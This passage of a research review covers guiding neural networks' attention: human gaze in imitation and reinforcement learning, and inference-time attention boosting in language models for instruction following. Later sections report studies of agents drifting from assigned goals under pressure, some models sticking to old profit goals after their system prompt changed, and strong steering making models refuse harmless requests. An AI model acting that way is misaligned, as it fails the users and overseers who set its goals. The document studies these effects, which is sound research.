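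The gradient of this penalty with respect to a patch's attention score is λ(*S*<sub>j</sub> − *G*<sub>j</sub>). In ordinary training, the gradient for a score includes the patch's attention weight as a factor, so a patch that gets little attention may continue to get little. The gaze penalty's gradient lacks this factor. If people look at a patch that gets little attention from the network, the penalty raises the patch's score, whether or not this immediately improves the network's movements. The penalty could therefore plausibly draw the network's attention to a neglected feature early in training.

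Across 18 tasks with real robots, the penalty raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%. The robots did not need an eye tracker after training. The researchers also tested on six tasks whether the benefit came from human gaze in particular.

| Target for the network's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| No target | 59.5% |
| Every patch equally | 49.5% |
| The centre of the image | 55.5% |
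| Gaze predicted by another program | 67.2% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |

The equal and central targets did worse than no target, so the benefit does not come simply from adding a penalty to attention. Predicted gaze provided a little over half the benefit of real gaze, which is encouraging because it is much easier to collect. The best results came with the penalty strength, λ, at 0.001. The benefit disappeared at 0.01, and the success rate was only 38% at 10, evidently because forcing the network to look where people look interferes with learning what to do.

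Half the trials used familiar scenes, and in the other half the researchers moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors. The penalty improved results by about 11 percentage points in the familiar scenes and 10 in the changed ones. It seems to have made the robots more capable in general, perhaps by helping them find small objects and handles. If it had worked mainly by stopping them from relying on misleading features, the benefit would probably have been larger in the changed scenes.

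Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tested more directly whether gaze data can keep a network from relying on a misleading cue. They recorded the actions and gaze of people playing 15 Atari games and trained networks to imitate the players. In one version, they added a symbol to the screen showing the player's previous action. Players often repeat an action, so a network can predict their next move quite well by copying the symbol, without learning to play. During training, a gaze penalty discourages differences between a map of where the network is most active and a map of where the person was looking.

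The gaze penalty improved scores by an average of 13% in the ordinary games and 27% in the games with the symbol. The larger improvement with the symbol is some evidence that the penalty made the networks rely on it less. But in 11 of the 15 games, networks trained with both the symbol and the penalty still scored lower than networks trained with neither. In Demon Attack, the symbol cut the score of plain imitation from 734 to 263, and the penalty raised it to only 437.

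Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a network will ignore misleading features if those features don't affect where people look and if everything the network encodes can be recovered from the gaze map alone. They acknowledge that people sometimes look at distractions and that a useful network has to encode more than where someone looked. The proof therefore explains the idea behind the method but does not guarantee that it works.

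A gaze map also shows where to look but not which feature to use there. The maze agents had learned to reach a yellow line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Training them to look at the yellow line would not have taught them whether its colour or its shape mattered. Gaze can help more in cases like Pong, where the misleading feature and the right one are in different places.

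Both gaze experiments trained networks by imitation instead of reward. They show that attention can affect what a network learns from the same demonstrations, but not how long the effect would last if the network were later trained with rewards.

### Guidance followed by reinforcement learning

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, come closest to testing how long guidance lasts. They recorded people's eye movements in 7,109 trials as they answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched for something in a picture. They gave these recordings to a large AI model, which wrote step-by-step solutions that pointed to specific places in the image. A smaller model learned to imitate the solutions. It then had 400 steps of reinforcement learning, in which 95% of the reward depended on the answer, the rest on its format, and none on human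 gaze.

The researchers compared several ways of using the recordings. In one, the large model had to explain every place where the person's eyes had rested. In another, it could treat these places as suggestions, leaving some out and adding others. A control model learned from solutions written without any gaze data. The table also shows how well each model's pointing predicted where people looked. A score of 1 bit means the model gave the places where people looked about twice the probability that a uniform guess would.

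| Solutions the model imitated | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after | Match with gaze before | Match with gaze after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without gaze | 64.2% | 68.8% | 0.71 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Gaze as a suggestion | 65.3% | 68.8% | 0.84 bits | 1.15 bits |
| Every resting place explained | 55.9% | 65.3% | 1.04 bits | 1.03 bits |

Using human gaze as a suggestion had a lasting effect on how the model reasoned. After reinforcement learning, the gaze-guided model still matched human gaze better than the control did, and it broke problems into parts more often. The control spent more effort checking answers it had already reached. The gaze-guided model also pointed to the right place 84% of the time, compared with 80% for the control, but the two models were equally accurate.

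That equality may help explain why the difference lasted. The reward was almost entirely for correct answers, and both ways of reasoning produced them equally often, so there was little pressure to abandon either one, as when a coin and a corner always earn the same reward. By contrast, the strictest use of gaze began with the best match to human gaze but much lower accuracy. After reinforcement learning, its advantage over the control had shrunk from 0.33 bits to 0.04, mainly because the control had caught up.

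The study's error bars come from repeating the tests, not the training, so some of the differences could be due to chance in a single training run. The gaze data reached the model through written solutions, and nobody adjusted or measured its attention weights. The most important limitation is that both models were still trying to answer the question. Sarch and colleagues changed how a model pursues its goal and showed that the change can survive further training, but they did not give it a choice between two goals.

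### Better performance and changed goals

Researchers often treat an agent's failure in a modified game as evidence that it learned the wrong goal. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, make this argument with HackAtari, a set of more than 220 modified Atari games. The modifications change values in the game's memory, and most are meant to make the game easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one modified version stops all the cars.

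In a comparison on 15 games, about 130 people each practised one game, played it for a score, and then played a modified version. Their average scores rose in 13 of the games. Agents trained on the original games usually did much worse on the modified ones. Even IMPALA, one of the more robust image-based methods, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. Agents that received objects instead of raw images handled colour changes well but still failed in many games when the rules or movements changed. The readable agents with decision trees lost the least performance, about 20% overall.

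The comparison with people is somewhat unfair because they always played the modified game last, after up to half an hour of practice. They could also keep learning during the test, while the agents could not. Some of the human improvement may therefore come from practice. Even so, it is striking that highly trained agents do badly at modified games that beginners find easier than the originals.

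Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned misaligned policies. In many cases, a simpler explanation is that the agents had lost a capability. A game that is easier for a person can still be unfamiliar to a network. For example, a Freeway agent may have learned to time its steps by the movement of the cars and have no useful response to cars that stand still. It could then fail to cross the road without having learned to pursue anything else.

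An agent that plays well after a change of colours has become more robust, but its goal may be the same as before. To show that guiding attention changed a goal, researchers would have to train agents with the same reward but different guidance, remove the guidance, and let each agent choose between two objects within reach. The Pong agents with masked images come closest to this test, since they followed the ball when it separated from the opponent. But their masks stayed on during the test, and the researchers measured scores rather than where the paddles went.

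Someone also has to know what the agent should attend to. In Pong, finding this out took a readable agent, a decision tree that looked suspicious and a specially modified game. By then, the researchers could also have trained agents on a version in which the opponent stops moving, so that following it no longer helps. According to Blüml and colleagues, earlier work found that ordinary image-based agents do as well on the modified games as on the originals when trained directly on the modified ones. Human gaze is more promising in this respect, because it can guide the agent away from a misleading feature before anyone has identified that feature.

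## How attention is steered inside a transformer

A program can also redirect attention in a trained language model while the model runs. Someone marks part of the prompt, usually an instruction, and the program increases the attention that the model's heads give to the marked words. The methods below leave the model's learned parameters unchanged and alter numbers that it computes anew for each prompt, so its usual behaviour returns once the program stops. Some effects can linger within a conversation, because earlier replies remain in the model's input and it may reuse keys and values that it computed under steering.

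In *Controlling the Focus of Pretrained Language Generation Models*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2022) added a fixed number to the attention scores of highlighted sentences. They used this only as a simple baseline, partly because they doubted that attention weights show what matters. In a dialogue task, the sentence with the most attention matched one that people had highlighted only 29% of the time, compared with 62% for the sentence whose removal most reduced the probability of the reply. Their own method learned a small set of vectors that rescale and shift the model's representations of highlighted and other words. Later researchers returned to changing the attention weights.

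### Multiplying weights and adding to scores

The best-known method is PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach), which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. The user puts emphasis marks around some of the text. In certain heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weight of every unmarked position by α = 0.01, then divides all the weights by their new total:

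$$a'_j=\begin{cases} a_j/C & \text{if } j \text{ is marked}\\ \alpha\,a_j/C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad C=\sum_{\text{marked}}a_j+\alpha\sum_{\text{unmarked}}a_j .$$

Because of the final division, only the ratios between weights matter, so shrinking the other words' weights to a hundredth has the same effect as multiplying the marked words' weights by 100. Zhang and colleagues chose to shrink the other weights because this can be more numerically stable.

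Other methods add a constant *B* to the scores of the marked positions before the softmax. This amounts to the same thing, since

$$e^{s_j+B}=e^{B}\,e^{s_j},$$

and the softmax then divides by the new total, just as PASTA does. Multiplying a weight by *M* and renormalising therefore equals adding ln *M* to its score. PASTA's factor of 100 corresponds to adding about 4.6. If the marked words start with a share *p* of a head's attention, their new share is

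$$p'=\frac{Mp}{Mp+1-p}.$$

Both versions preserve the relative weights of the marked words, which adding a constant to the weights after the softmax would not do. Weights of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 keep their ratio of 6:3:1 when multiplied by the same number, but adding 1 to each makes them almost equal. Zhang and colleagues rejected adding a constant for this reason.

In the earlier example of a head with three positions, the values were 10, 20 and 30, the third position had 9% of the attention, and the output was 14.2. Multiplying the third weight by 5 raises the output to 18.4. Multiplying it by 100 raises the output to 28.4, which contains very little information from the first two positions.

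### Three rules applied to the same head

Suppose that an instruction holds 10% of a head's attention. If PASTA has selected this head, the instruction's share jumps to 92%.

InstaBoost is gentler but acts in every head of every layer, adding the same constant to the instruction's attention scores (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025, *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*). The method has no default strength; Guardieiro and colleagues used validation data to choose a multiplier between 1 and 20. If the instruction starts with 10% of the attention, a multiplier of 5, which means adding 1.61 to each score, raises its share to 36%, and a multiplier of 20 raises it to 69%.

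SpotLight also covers all heads, but it acts only where the instruction's share is below a target. As Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026) explain in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, it measures the current share ψ separately for each position and head, then multiplies the instruction's weights by the target divided by ψ. With a target of 30%, the multiplier here is 3. This raises the share only to 25%, because the larger weights also increase the total by which the softmax divides. Reaching exactly 30% would take a multiplier of

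$$M=\frac{0.3\times(1-0.1)}{0.1\times(1-0.3)}\approx 3.86 .$$

Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the new share lies between target/(1 + target) and the target. They normally set the target at 10% in their experiments, so SpotLight would not adjust this head.

The rules differ most in how they treat heads that pay the instruction little attention. The table shows the instruction's share after each rule.

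| Share before steering | PASTA, in a selected head | InstaBoost, multiplier 5 | SpotLight, target 30% | SpotLight, target 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.5% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 4.8% | 23.3% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 35.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A fixed boost barely affects a head that gives the instruction almost no attention, but SpotLight changes such a head more than any other. If the target is 30% and the instruction starts with 0.1% of the head's attention, SpotLight's multiplier is 300. This could be a problem if the head gives the instruction little attention because it has another function, such as tracking the previous word.

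SpotLight's undershooting may also explain why it did much better at high targets than a variant that rescales the weights after the softmax to match the target. Venkateswaran and Contractor, who compared the two, attribute the difference to the smoother effect of adjusting scores, but adjusting scores and rescaling weights are equivalent when the multiplier is the same. The variant probably did worse because it steered attention more strongly. If the target is 90% and the instruction starts at 10%, a method that hits the target gives it 90% of the attention, whereas SpotLight gives it 50%.

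### Choosing the heads

PASTA does not steer every head because, in a formatting task, doing so made the model LLaMA-7B perform worse than it did without steering. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for suitable heads:

1. They take about 1,000 examples from each of several tasks.
2. They steer one head at a time and measure how well the model does each task.
3. They rank the heads separately for each task.
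4. They keep the heads that appear among the top *k* for every task.

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 in total. With *k* set to 400, 53 heads ranked in the top *k* for all four tasks. If the rankings were unrelated, about 24 would have, so some heads seem to be useful across tasks. The agreement was weaker in GPT-J, an older model with 448 heads, where 111 were in the top 300 for every task, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. Steering more makes the model follow the marked text more closely, but the quality of its answers eventually falls.

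According to *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), the search takes one run of the model for each combination of example, layer and head, or about a million runs per task for LLaMA-7B. The paper's comparison with PASTA uses only 10 or 11 examples for the search, to be fair to methods that need no preparation. So few examples must give a very noisy ranking, so the comparison may make PASTA look worse than it is.

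*Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) describes a search that first steers whole layers, then tests individual heads only in the layers that performed best. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, keeping six layers takes 224 tests, while testing every head would take 1,024. The search could miss an effective head in a layer that performs poorly as a whole, since Zhang and colleagues found that heads within the same layer often differ a lot.

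Venkateswaran and Contractor avoid the search because users change their instructions all the time and every new model would need its own search. They found that steering a single head, or all the heads in one layer, often made Llama 3.1 8B worse at following instructions than no steering. Steering all heads in all layers worked best.

This seems to contradict the finding that led to PASTA's search, but the strength of the steering probably explains much of the difference. PASTA multiplies the marked words' weights by 100 wherever it acts. Doing that in every head removes most of the attention to the other text throughout the model. With a target of 10%, SpotLight never raises the instruction's share of attention above 10%. The two teams also used different models and tasks, so the comparison is imperfect.

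Guardieiro and colleagues give another reason to skip the search. A modest fixed boost does little in heads that barely attend to the instruction, so there is less need to identify those heads and leave them out.

Training can also determine which heads to steer. *HAS* (2026) describes a video summarisation method that gives each candidate head a gate and a strength, then trains these numbers by gradient descent while the model stays frozen. The trained numbers are part of the steering program, so removing the program leaves the original model.

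### When boosting helps, and what it trades away

Guardieiro and colleagues also offer a theory of why boosting works, based on Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that treats a transformer layer as a system of if-then rules. Some rules come from the instruction, and others from the rest of the prompt and what the model has worked out so far. At each step, the layer spreads its attention over the rules that currently apply and adds their conclusions to its list of facts.

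Suppose that *m* instruction rules and *k* competing rules apply, and that all have equal scores to begin with. After a boost with multiplier *M*, the instruction rules together receive a share *mM*/(*mM* + *k*) of the attention. To make the model forget a fact or accept an unsupported one, a misleading passage now has to push harder by a factor of at least

$$F=\frac{mM+k}{m+k}.$$

With a multiplier of 5, *F* is 3 if half the rules that apply come from the instruction, 1.4 if a tenth do, and 1.04 if a hundredth do. Boosting therefore protects an instruction well only when the instruction already supplies a fair share of the relevant rules.

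The drawback of this protection is that a uniform boost divides the weight of every competing rule by the same factor *F*, whether the text is misleading or useful. If *F* is 3, a malicious sentence in the prompt loses two-thirds of its weight, and so does the user's question. If the weight of useful text falls too low, the model misses details it needs. A model told to sound sad, for instance, might express sadness without answering the question.

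The theory also implies that long answers weaken the boost. The facts established at each step count as additional competing rules, so *k* keeps growing and *F* moves back towards 1. A fixed multiplier cannot compensate for this, but SpotLight's multiplier rises when the instruction's share of attention falls below the target. That may be an advantage in long conversations, although it also takes attention away from everything said since the instruction.

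The theory also limits how strong the boost can be. Irrelevant rules normally score much lower than relevant ones, and the boost must be smaller than that gap. Otherwise, an irrelevant rule could compete with text that matters. For example, a rule about refusing medical questions might affect an answer about cooking.

The protection is also less certain when a misleading passage works directly against an instruction rule. The theory still gives a minimum for how strong the passage's influence must be to cancel the rule, but with many competing rules this minimum can fall to zero, which guarantees no protection.

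Guardieiro and colleagues tested these predictions on a small model trained on logic puzzles. They added misleading text, which they could repeat to strengthen its effect. With larger boosts, it took more repetitions to make the model forget facts or ignore rules. A boost of 2.5, equivalent to a multiplier of about 12, lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary puzzles only from 99.6% to 99.3%. This is good evidence for the theory in the setting they designed it for. Language models are messier, because their heads do not give equal scores to everything relevant and many instructions are hard to express as simple rules.

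### Editing the keys

Changing a word's key can also make a head attend to it more. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), mainly for efficiency. PASTA needs each head's full table of attention weights, which has about 19 million entries for a prompt of 4,362 tokens. Widely used software such as FlashAttention saves time and memory by never storing this table. SEKA works with such software because it edits the keys before the model computes attention.

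Li and colleagues measured the overhead on a model with about 8 billion parameters, using prompts that averaged 4,362 tokens. AdaSEKA is a variant that adapts to the prompt.

| Method | Time per prompt | Peak memory, 10 prompts at once |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.55 s | 27.6 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 s | 50.8 GB |
| SEKA | 0.58 s | 27.7 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 s | 43.2 GB |

PASTA's extra overhead comes from its implementation and is not strictly required by its formula. A program could give every query an extra entry of 1 and every marked key an extra entry of *B*√*d*, with 0 for the other keys. The scaled dot product would then add *B* to only the marked keys' scores, without the program having to store the table. The same method would work for InstaBoost but would be harder for SpotLight, which has to measure the current share of attention before choosing a multiplier. In Venkateswaran and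 Contractor's tests, SpotLight increased running time by between 3% and 33%, and they note that it also uses more memory.

SEKA needs some preparation, but no training of the model. Li and colleagues show the model passages on their own, with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one, and record the keys that each head computes for the same words. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the main directions in the keys associated with relevance. A matrix *P* extracts the part of a key that lies along those directions, and SEKA adds some of it back:

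$$k'_j=k_j+g\,Pk_j\quad\Rightarrow\quad s'_j=s_j+g\,\frac{q\cdot Pk_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Here *g* sets the strength. The full method averages two such edits, the second of which comes from the irrelevant questions.

With SEKA, the change in score depends on the query, whereas a fixed boost is the same for every query. Suppose a key is (3, 1), the relevant direction is the first coordinate, and *g* is 0.5, so the key becomes (4.5, 1). For a query of (2, 1), the dot product rises from 7 to 10. For a query of (−2, 1), it falls from −5 to −8, and the head attends less to the word. SEKA therefore amplifies a match, or a mismatch, that already exists along the chosen directions. This may be why random directions also worked fairly well in many of Li and colleagues' tests, as long as the team chose the heads carefully.

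The researchers measure how far each head's keys move when the question changes from irrelevant to relevant, and edit only the heads where this movement exceeds a threshold. These heads are mostly in the middle and later layers. This takes much less computation than testing the effect of steering each head, but the researchers still have to tune the threshold on validation data. In one experiment they edited between 31 and 58 of the model's 288 sets of keys, and in the comparison of computational overhead they edited 175.

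Li and colleagues designed AdaSEKA to reduce this tuning. It stores directions from four datasets covering different kinds of task, then mixes them according to the query at the last token of the prompt.

### Capital letters

People can also redirect a model's attention without access to its workings. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed only which letters in a prompt were capitals. In their main test model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, capitalizing every letter of the key words raised those words' share of attention by about 2.1 percentage points. Alternating upper and lower case raised it by 2.8 points but made the model's answers less accurate. All seven non-reasoning language models they tested responded similarly.

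Standing out from the surrounding text may explain only part of this. When the researchers put the entire prompt in capitals, the key words still gained 1.2 points, although they no longer stood out. Capitals can also change how the model divides words into tokens, and so change its input as well as its attention. This makes the result a less pure case of attention steering than adding a constant to the scores. Dillitzer and colleagues argue that token counts do not explain the effect, because it appeared in models that divide text quite differently.

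Two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, hardly responded to capital letters in the prompt. The researchers suggest that reasoning filters out superficial cues. The models may also attend mostly to their own reasoning by the time they answer, which would leave less attention for the capitals to redirect.

In models that also read images, unusual capitalisation in the written description drew attention away from the picture. The picture's share of attention fell by 1.9 points on average, with the largest drop in a reasoning model. Capitalising a word to make one of these models look for an object may therefore reduce its attention to the image as a whole.

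## What attention steering changes in a language model's behaviour

Steering a language model's attention towards an instruction usually makes the model follow it more often, but the gains are modest and vary with the task. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. One of their tests, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword three times. Without steering, the models followed every instruction in 43% of prompts on average. This rose to 51% with SpotLight and 44% with PASTA, the 2023 method.

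Venkateswaran and Contractor report an average relative improvement of 26% from SpotLight, but the scores in their table give an average of about 18%. The smallest model improved by 26%. Still, all seven models improved, by 5 to 11 percentage points.

SpotLight also raised the share of exact answers from 50% to 55% on questions that require combining facts from two of ten paragraphs. In this test the researchers marked the supporting facts, a hint that requires already knowing which facts matter. In another test with several kinds of constraint, SpotLight helped most with structure, such as output formats and punctuation. It did not make models better at following instructions to be helpful or supportive.

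Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstaBoost with the other methods, mainly on the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often this model's replies met the intended aim in four of the task types the researchers tested.

| Task | No instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persona | 16.0% | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Emotion | 4.3% | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
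| Question answering | 59.0% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Toxicity | 5.0% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

Most of the change in behaviour comes from the instruction itself. InstaBoost added about 19 points for emotions and 6.5 for personas, but nothing for the other two. SpotLight did best on emotions and worse than the plain instruction on the other three, though chance could explain those losses. Each team tested on tasks it had chosen and found its own method best overall, so it is hard to tell which is better. Both sets of results suggest that extra attention helps most with instructions about style and format.

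### The cost of stronger steering

In one example, Guardieiro and colleagues told the model to sound sad and asked it how it would define art. With SpotLight's target at 20% of attention, the model gave a mournful answer about art. At 40%, it ignored the question and wrote only about how sad it felt. With InstaBoost, the model still gave an answer about art at a multiplier of 19, though less fluently than at a multiplier of 3.

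Their theory predicts this loss of useful text when a boost is too strong. The loss may also have inflated some of the scores in the table. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that best produced the desired behaviour while keeping the text reasonably fluent. They did not require the reply to answer the question, so a sad but irrelevant reply could count as a success.

Venkateswaran and Contractor found a similar drawback when they used SpotLight to strengthen a safety rule. The system prompt, the text that sets a chatbot's behaviour before a conversation begins, told models to refuse harmful requests with the words "I cannot answer". SpotLight increased refusals of any kind by 6.2% on average and refusals in those exact words by 9.7%, so part of the benefit was in how the models worded their refusals.

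At SpotLight's normal setting, models answered harmless questions about as often as before. When the researchers raised the target, the two models they tested refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that sounded dangerous, such as how to "blow up" on social media. With PASTA, two of the seven models refused every harmless request. Extra attention to a rule evidently makes a model apply it more often without making the model better at distinguishing when the rule applies.

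Boosting attention to an instruction can also make a model discuss the instruction in its reply. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, told small chatbots to answer only in French and had them write 2,048 tokens. Boosting attention to the instruction raised the share of replies entirely in French from 31% to 94% in a model with half a billion parameters. A model three times as large discussed the instruction in the second half of 56% to 69% of its boosted replies, up from 19% without boosting. The test exaggerates this problem because it forced the models to keep writing after their stories had ended.

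### Repeating or rewording the instruction

Unlike steering attention, repeating an instruction doesn't require access to the model's internal workings. Venkateswaran and Contractor compared the two in five-turn conversations. Across the seven models, accuracy fell by 18.2% over the conversation without steering and by 9.3% with SpotLight. In the two models used to test repetition, repeating the instructions at every turn cut the decline from about 20% to about 5%. SpotLight still gave higher accuracy than repetition, and using both improved accuracy further. Repetition seems to prevent the decline at least as well as steering does, while steering raises accuracy from the start.

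Making an instruction more prominent can also be enough to change a model's behaviour. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that adding another task to a prompt made three models follow formatting instructions less often, with average losses of 6.0% to 10.2%. A more noticeable reminder almost eliminated the loss. The reminder helped most when the instruction was furthest from the end of the reply.

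For agents that work through many steps, the timing of reminders matters too. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a second agent that keeps notes on the first one's progress and decides when to remind it. This raised success rates by 8.3 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 6.8 points on τ²-Bench, two tests of agents that use tools. Reminding the agent at every step worked less well. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a steering agent that watches another agent search for information and intervenes when it strays, with gains of up to 17.11 points. Neither method changes attention weights, so developers can use them on models whose internals they cannot access, and attention steering is worth the extra effort only if it works better than well-timed reminders.

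### When an instruction becomes a goal

An instruction to use the word "blue" once restricts a single reply and can hardly be called a goal. But a model instructed to maximise a fund's profits can work as an agent, buying and selling over many steps as prices change. Under a behavioural definition, the agent has the goal of making profits for as long as it competently chooses them over other objectives. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) take much the same view in their *Technical Report* on goal drift. They treat agents as having goals where this helps to predict what the agents do, and make no claims about what happens inside them.

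An agent of this kind reads its goal from its prompt. As it works, its context grows and the goal becomes a smaller part of it. If the agent then attends less to the goal, it might pursue something else. Two lines of research are relevant, one on chatbots that stop following their instructions and the other on agents that stray from their objectives.

### Instructions that fade during a conversation

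In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of the chatbot LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. To test a chatbot at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's latest message with a test question. A program then scored how well the reply followed the system prompt, for instance by estimating how likely it was to be in French. Across 200 conversations, the chatbots followed their own system prompts less and less as the conversation went on. They also began to follow their partner's system prompt, which they had never seen and could only have picked up from the partner's replies.

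Li and colleagues suspected that the chatbots' attention to their system prompts was declining. They tracked one attention head in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, through 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level within each reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. They acknowledge that this only shows the drop in attention and the drift in behaviour happening together. The evidence is weaker still because it comes from one head, in a different model from the one whose drift they had measured.

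Their remedy, split-softmax, increases the system prompt's share of attention by raising it to a power below one. Taking the square root, for example, turns a share of 4% into 20%. They compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt, adjusting both methods to lower the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by the same amount. Split-softmax kept the chatbot to its instructions at least as well as repetition did, without taking up extra space in the context.

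However, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later. If fading attention were the main cause of the drift, a remedy aimed at attention should have its biggest advantage late, when the most attention has been lost. The comparison is inconclusive because repetition also places fresh copies of the instruction close to each new reply.

Xiang tested the cause more directly, by changing attention and measuring how long a prompt's influence lasted. Each model received two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, so any remaining difference between its internal states had to come from the prompts. In trained models, beyond the first few layers, the difference δ shrank with the number of tokens *t* that followed the prompt, roughly as

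$$\delta\propto t^{-\alpha},$$

with α between about 0.55 and 0.7. Xiang then boosted attention to the prompt by an amount that grew with the length of the text. As a control, Xiang boosted an equally long passage just after the prompt. The table shows the results near the end of the network in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The fourth column uses the formula to work out how much of the difference would remain after the text had grown 64-fold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rise is a cost.

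| Boost | Text boosted | α | Difference remaining | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.65 | 7% | None |
| Half strength | Prompt | 0.48 | 14% | 2.6% |
| Half strength | Later passage | 0.63 | 7% | 1.3% |
| Full strength | Prompt | 0.25 | 35% | 16.1% |
| Full strength | Later passage | 0.53 | 11% | 10.3% |

Boosting the prompt preserved its influence much better than boosting the later passage, so the growing competition for attention seems to cause the fading. That result concerns internal states in a small model, and the effect on behaviour is less certain. In eight-turn conversations with a larger chatbot, 78% stayed in French throughout without a boost and 84% to 91% did with one, but each setting had only 32 conversations. A constant boost did about as well as one that grew with the conversation.

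Xiang also found that attention weights were a poor guide to how much influence a prompt had. Trained models give a lot of attention to tokens that carry little information about the prompt, especially the first one. *SinkTrack* (2026) describes a method that uses the first token as an anchor for the original instructions or image, since that token keeps a high share of attention throughout.

### Goal drift in agents

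Arike and colleagues studied agents that manage an investment fund in a simulation. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invests in, while news articles and emails pressure it to pursue profits instead. Other runs swap the two goals. The researchers score drift from 0 to 1, based on how much less of its budget the agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal than it would without the pressure.

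The experiments covered four models from 2024. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Adding a few sentences saying this was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

In a harder test, agents had instructions to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Most agents drifted more after a longer first phase, often because they failed to sell the stocks they had bought for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over that much text, a system prompt of 500 tokens would get about half a percent of it. A capable model can evidently keep its goal even when the prompt is a tiny part of the context.

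Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the goal causes drift by replacing the first phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most agents then drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier actions with nonsense, drift increased with the amount of nonsense. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they copy patterns from their own history.

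The nonsense experiment is weak support for this. An agent that copies nonsense cannot use its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score even though it has lost a capability rather than changed its goal. Most of the correlations with drift in the original test were not significant. The repeated token is also an imperfect test of distance, since attention heads may ignore it easily, leaving more attention for the goal than a real trading history would. Attention could still play a part, because the researchers did not measure it.

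More recent work gives better evidence that an agent's history matters. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with a stronger prompt and newer models, mostly from 2025. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably over 30 steps of pressure. But when the other models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several carried on as it had. Only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to its goal across the experiments. Some of the others recognised the right goal but kept the wrong stocks. In a similar simulation of an emergency room, most models recovered, so the problem depends on the setting.

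Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt from profits to emissions after 15 steps. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while a version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. The current prompt determined the goal in the models that switched, but the others seem to have been influenced more by the record of their earlier actions.

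Boosting attention to the goal might help an agent resist a misleading history. But the agent needs the prices and holdings in that same history to trade well, and a strong boost would also reduce its attention to them.

Some researchers have begun to measure or steer attention in agents. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that use tools and carry memories from earlier tasks. When the memories were biased, attention moved towards them and away from the user's request and the tool's description. Replacing some words in the memories with synonyms, so that they no longer matched words elsewhere in the prompt, reduced drift from 0.331 to 0.237. Most of the drift remained, and the experiment changed the text rather than the attention, so the shift in attention may not have caused the drift.

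*Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) describes a method that boosts each agent's attention to the most relevant parts of the group's earlier conversation. It always boosts attention to the current request too, so that old messages do not outweigh it. This is close to steering an agent towards its objective, but it does not put two objectives in conflict. A more direct test would be to run the trading simulation with SpotLight or InstaBoost applied to the goal, and compare the results with those from a more strongly worded prompt.

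### Prompted goals and trained dispositions

Attention steering passes the conflict test in simple cases. With steering, a chatbot that would otherwise slip into English keeps to French and can still tell a story. It is unknown whether steering would keep an agent to its objective under pressure, since none of these studies tested that.

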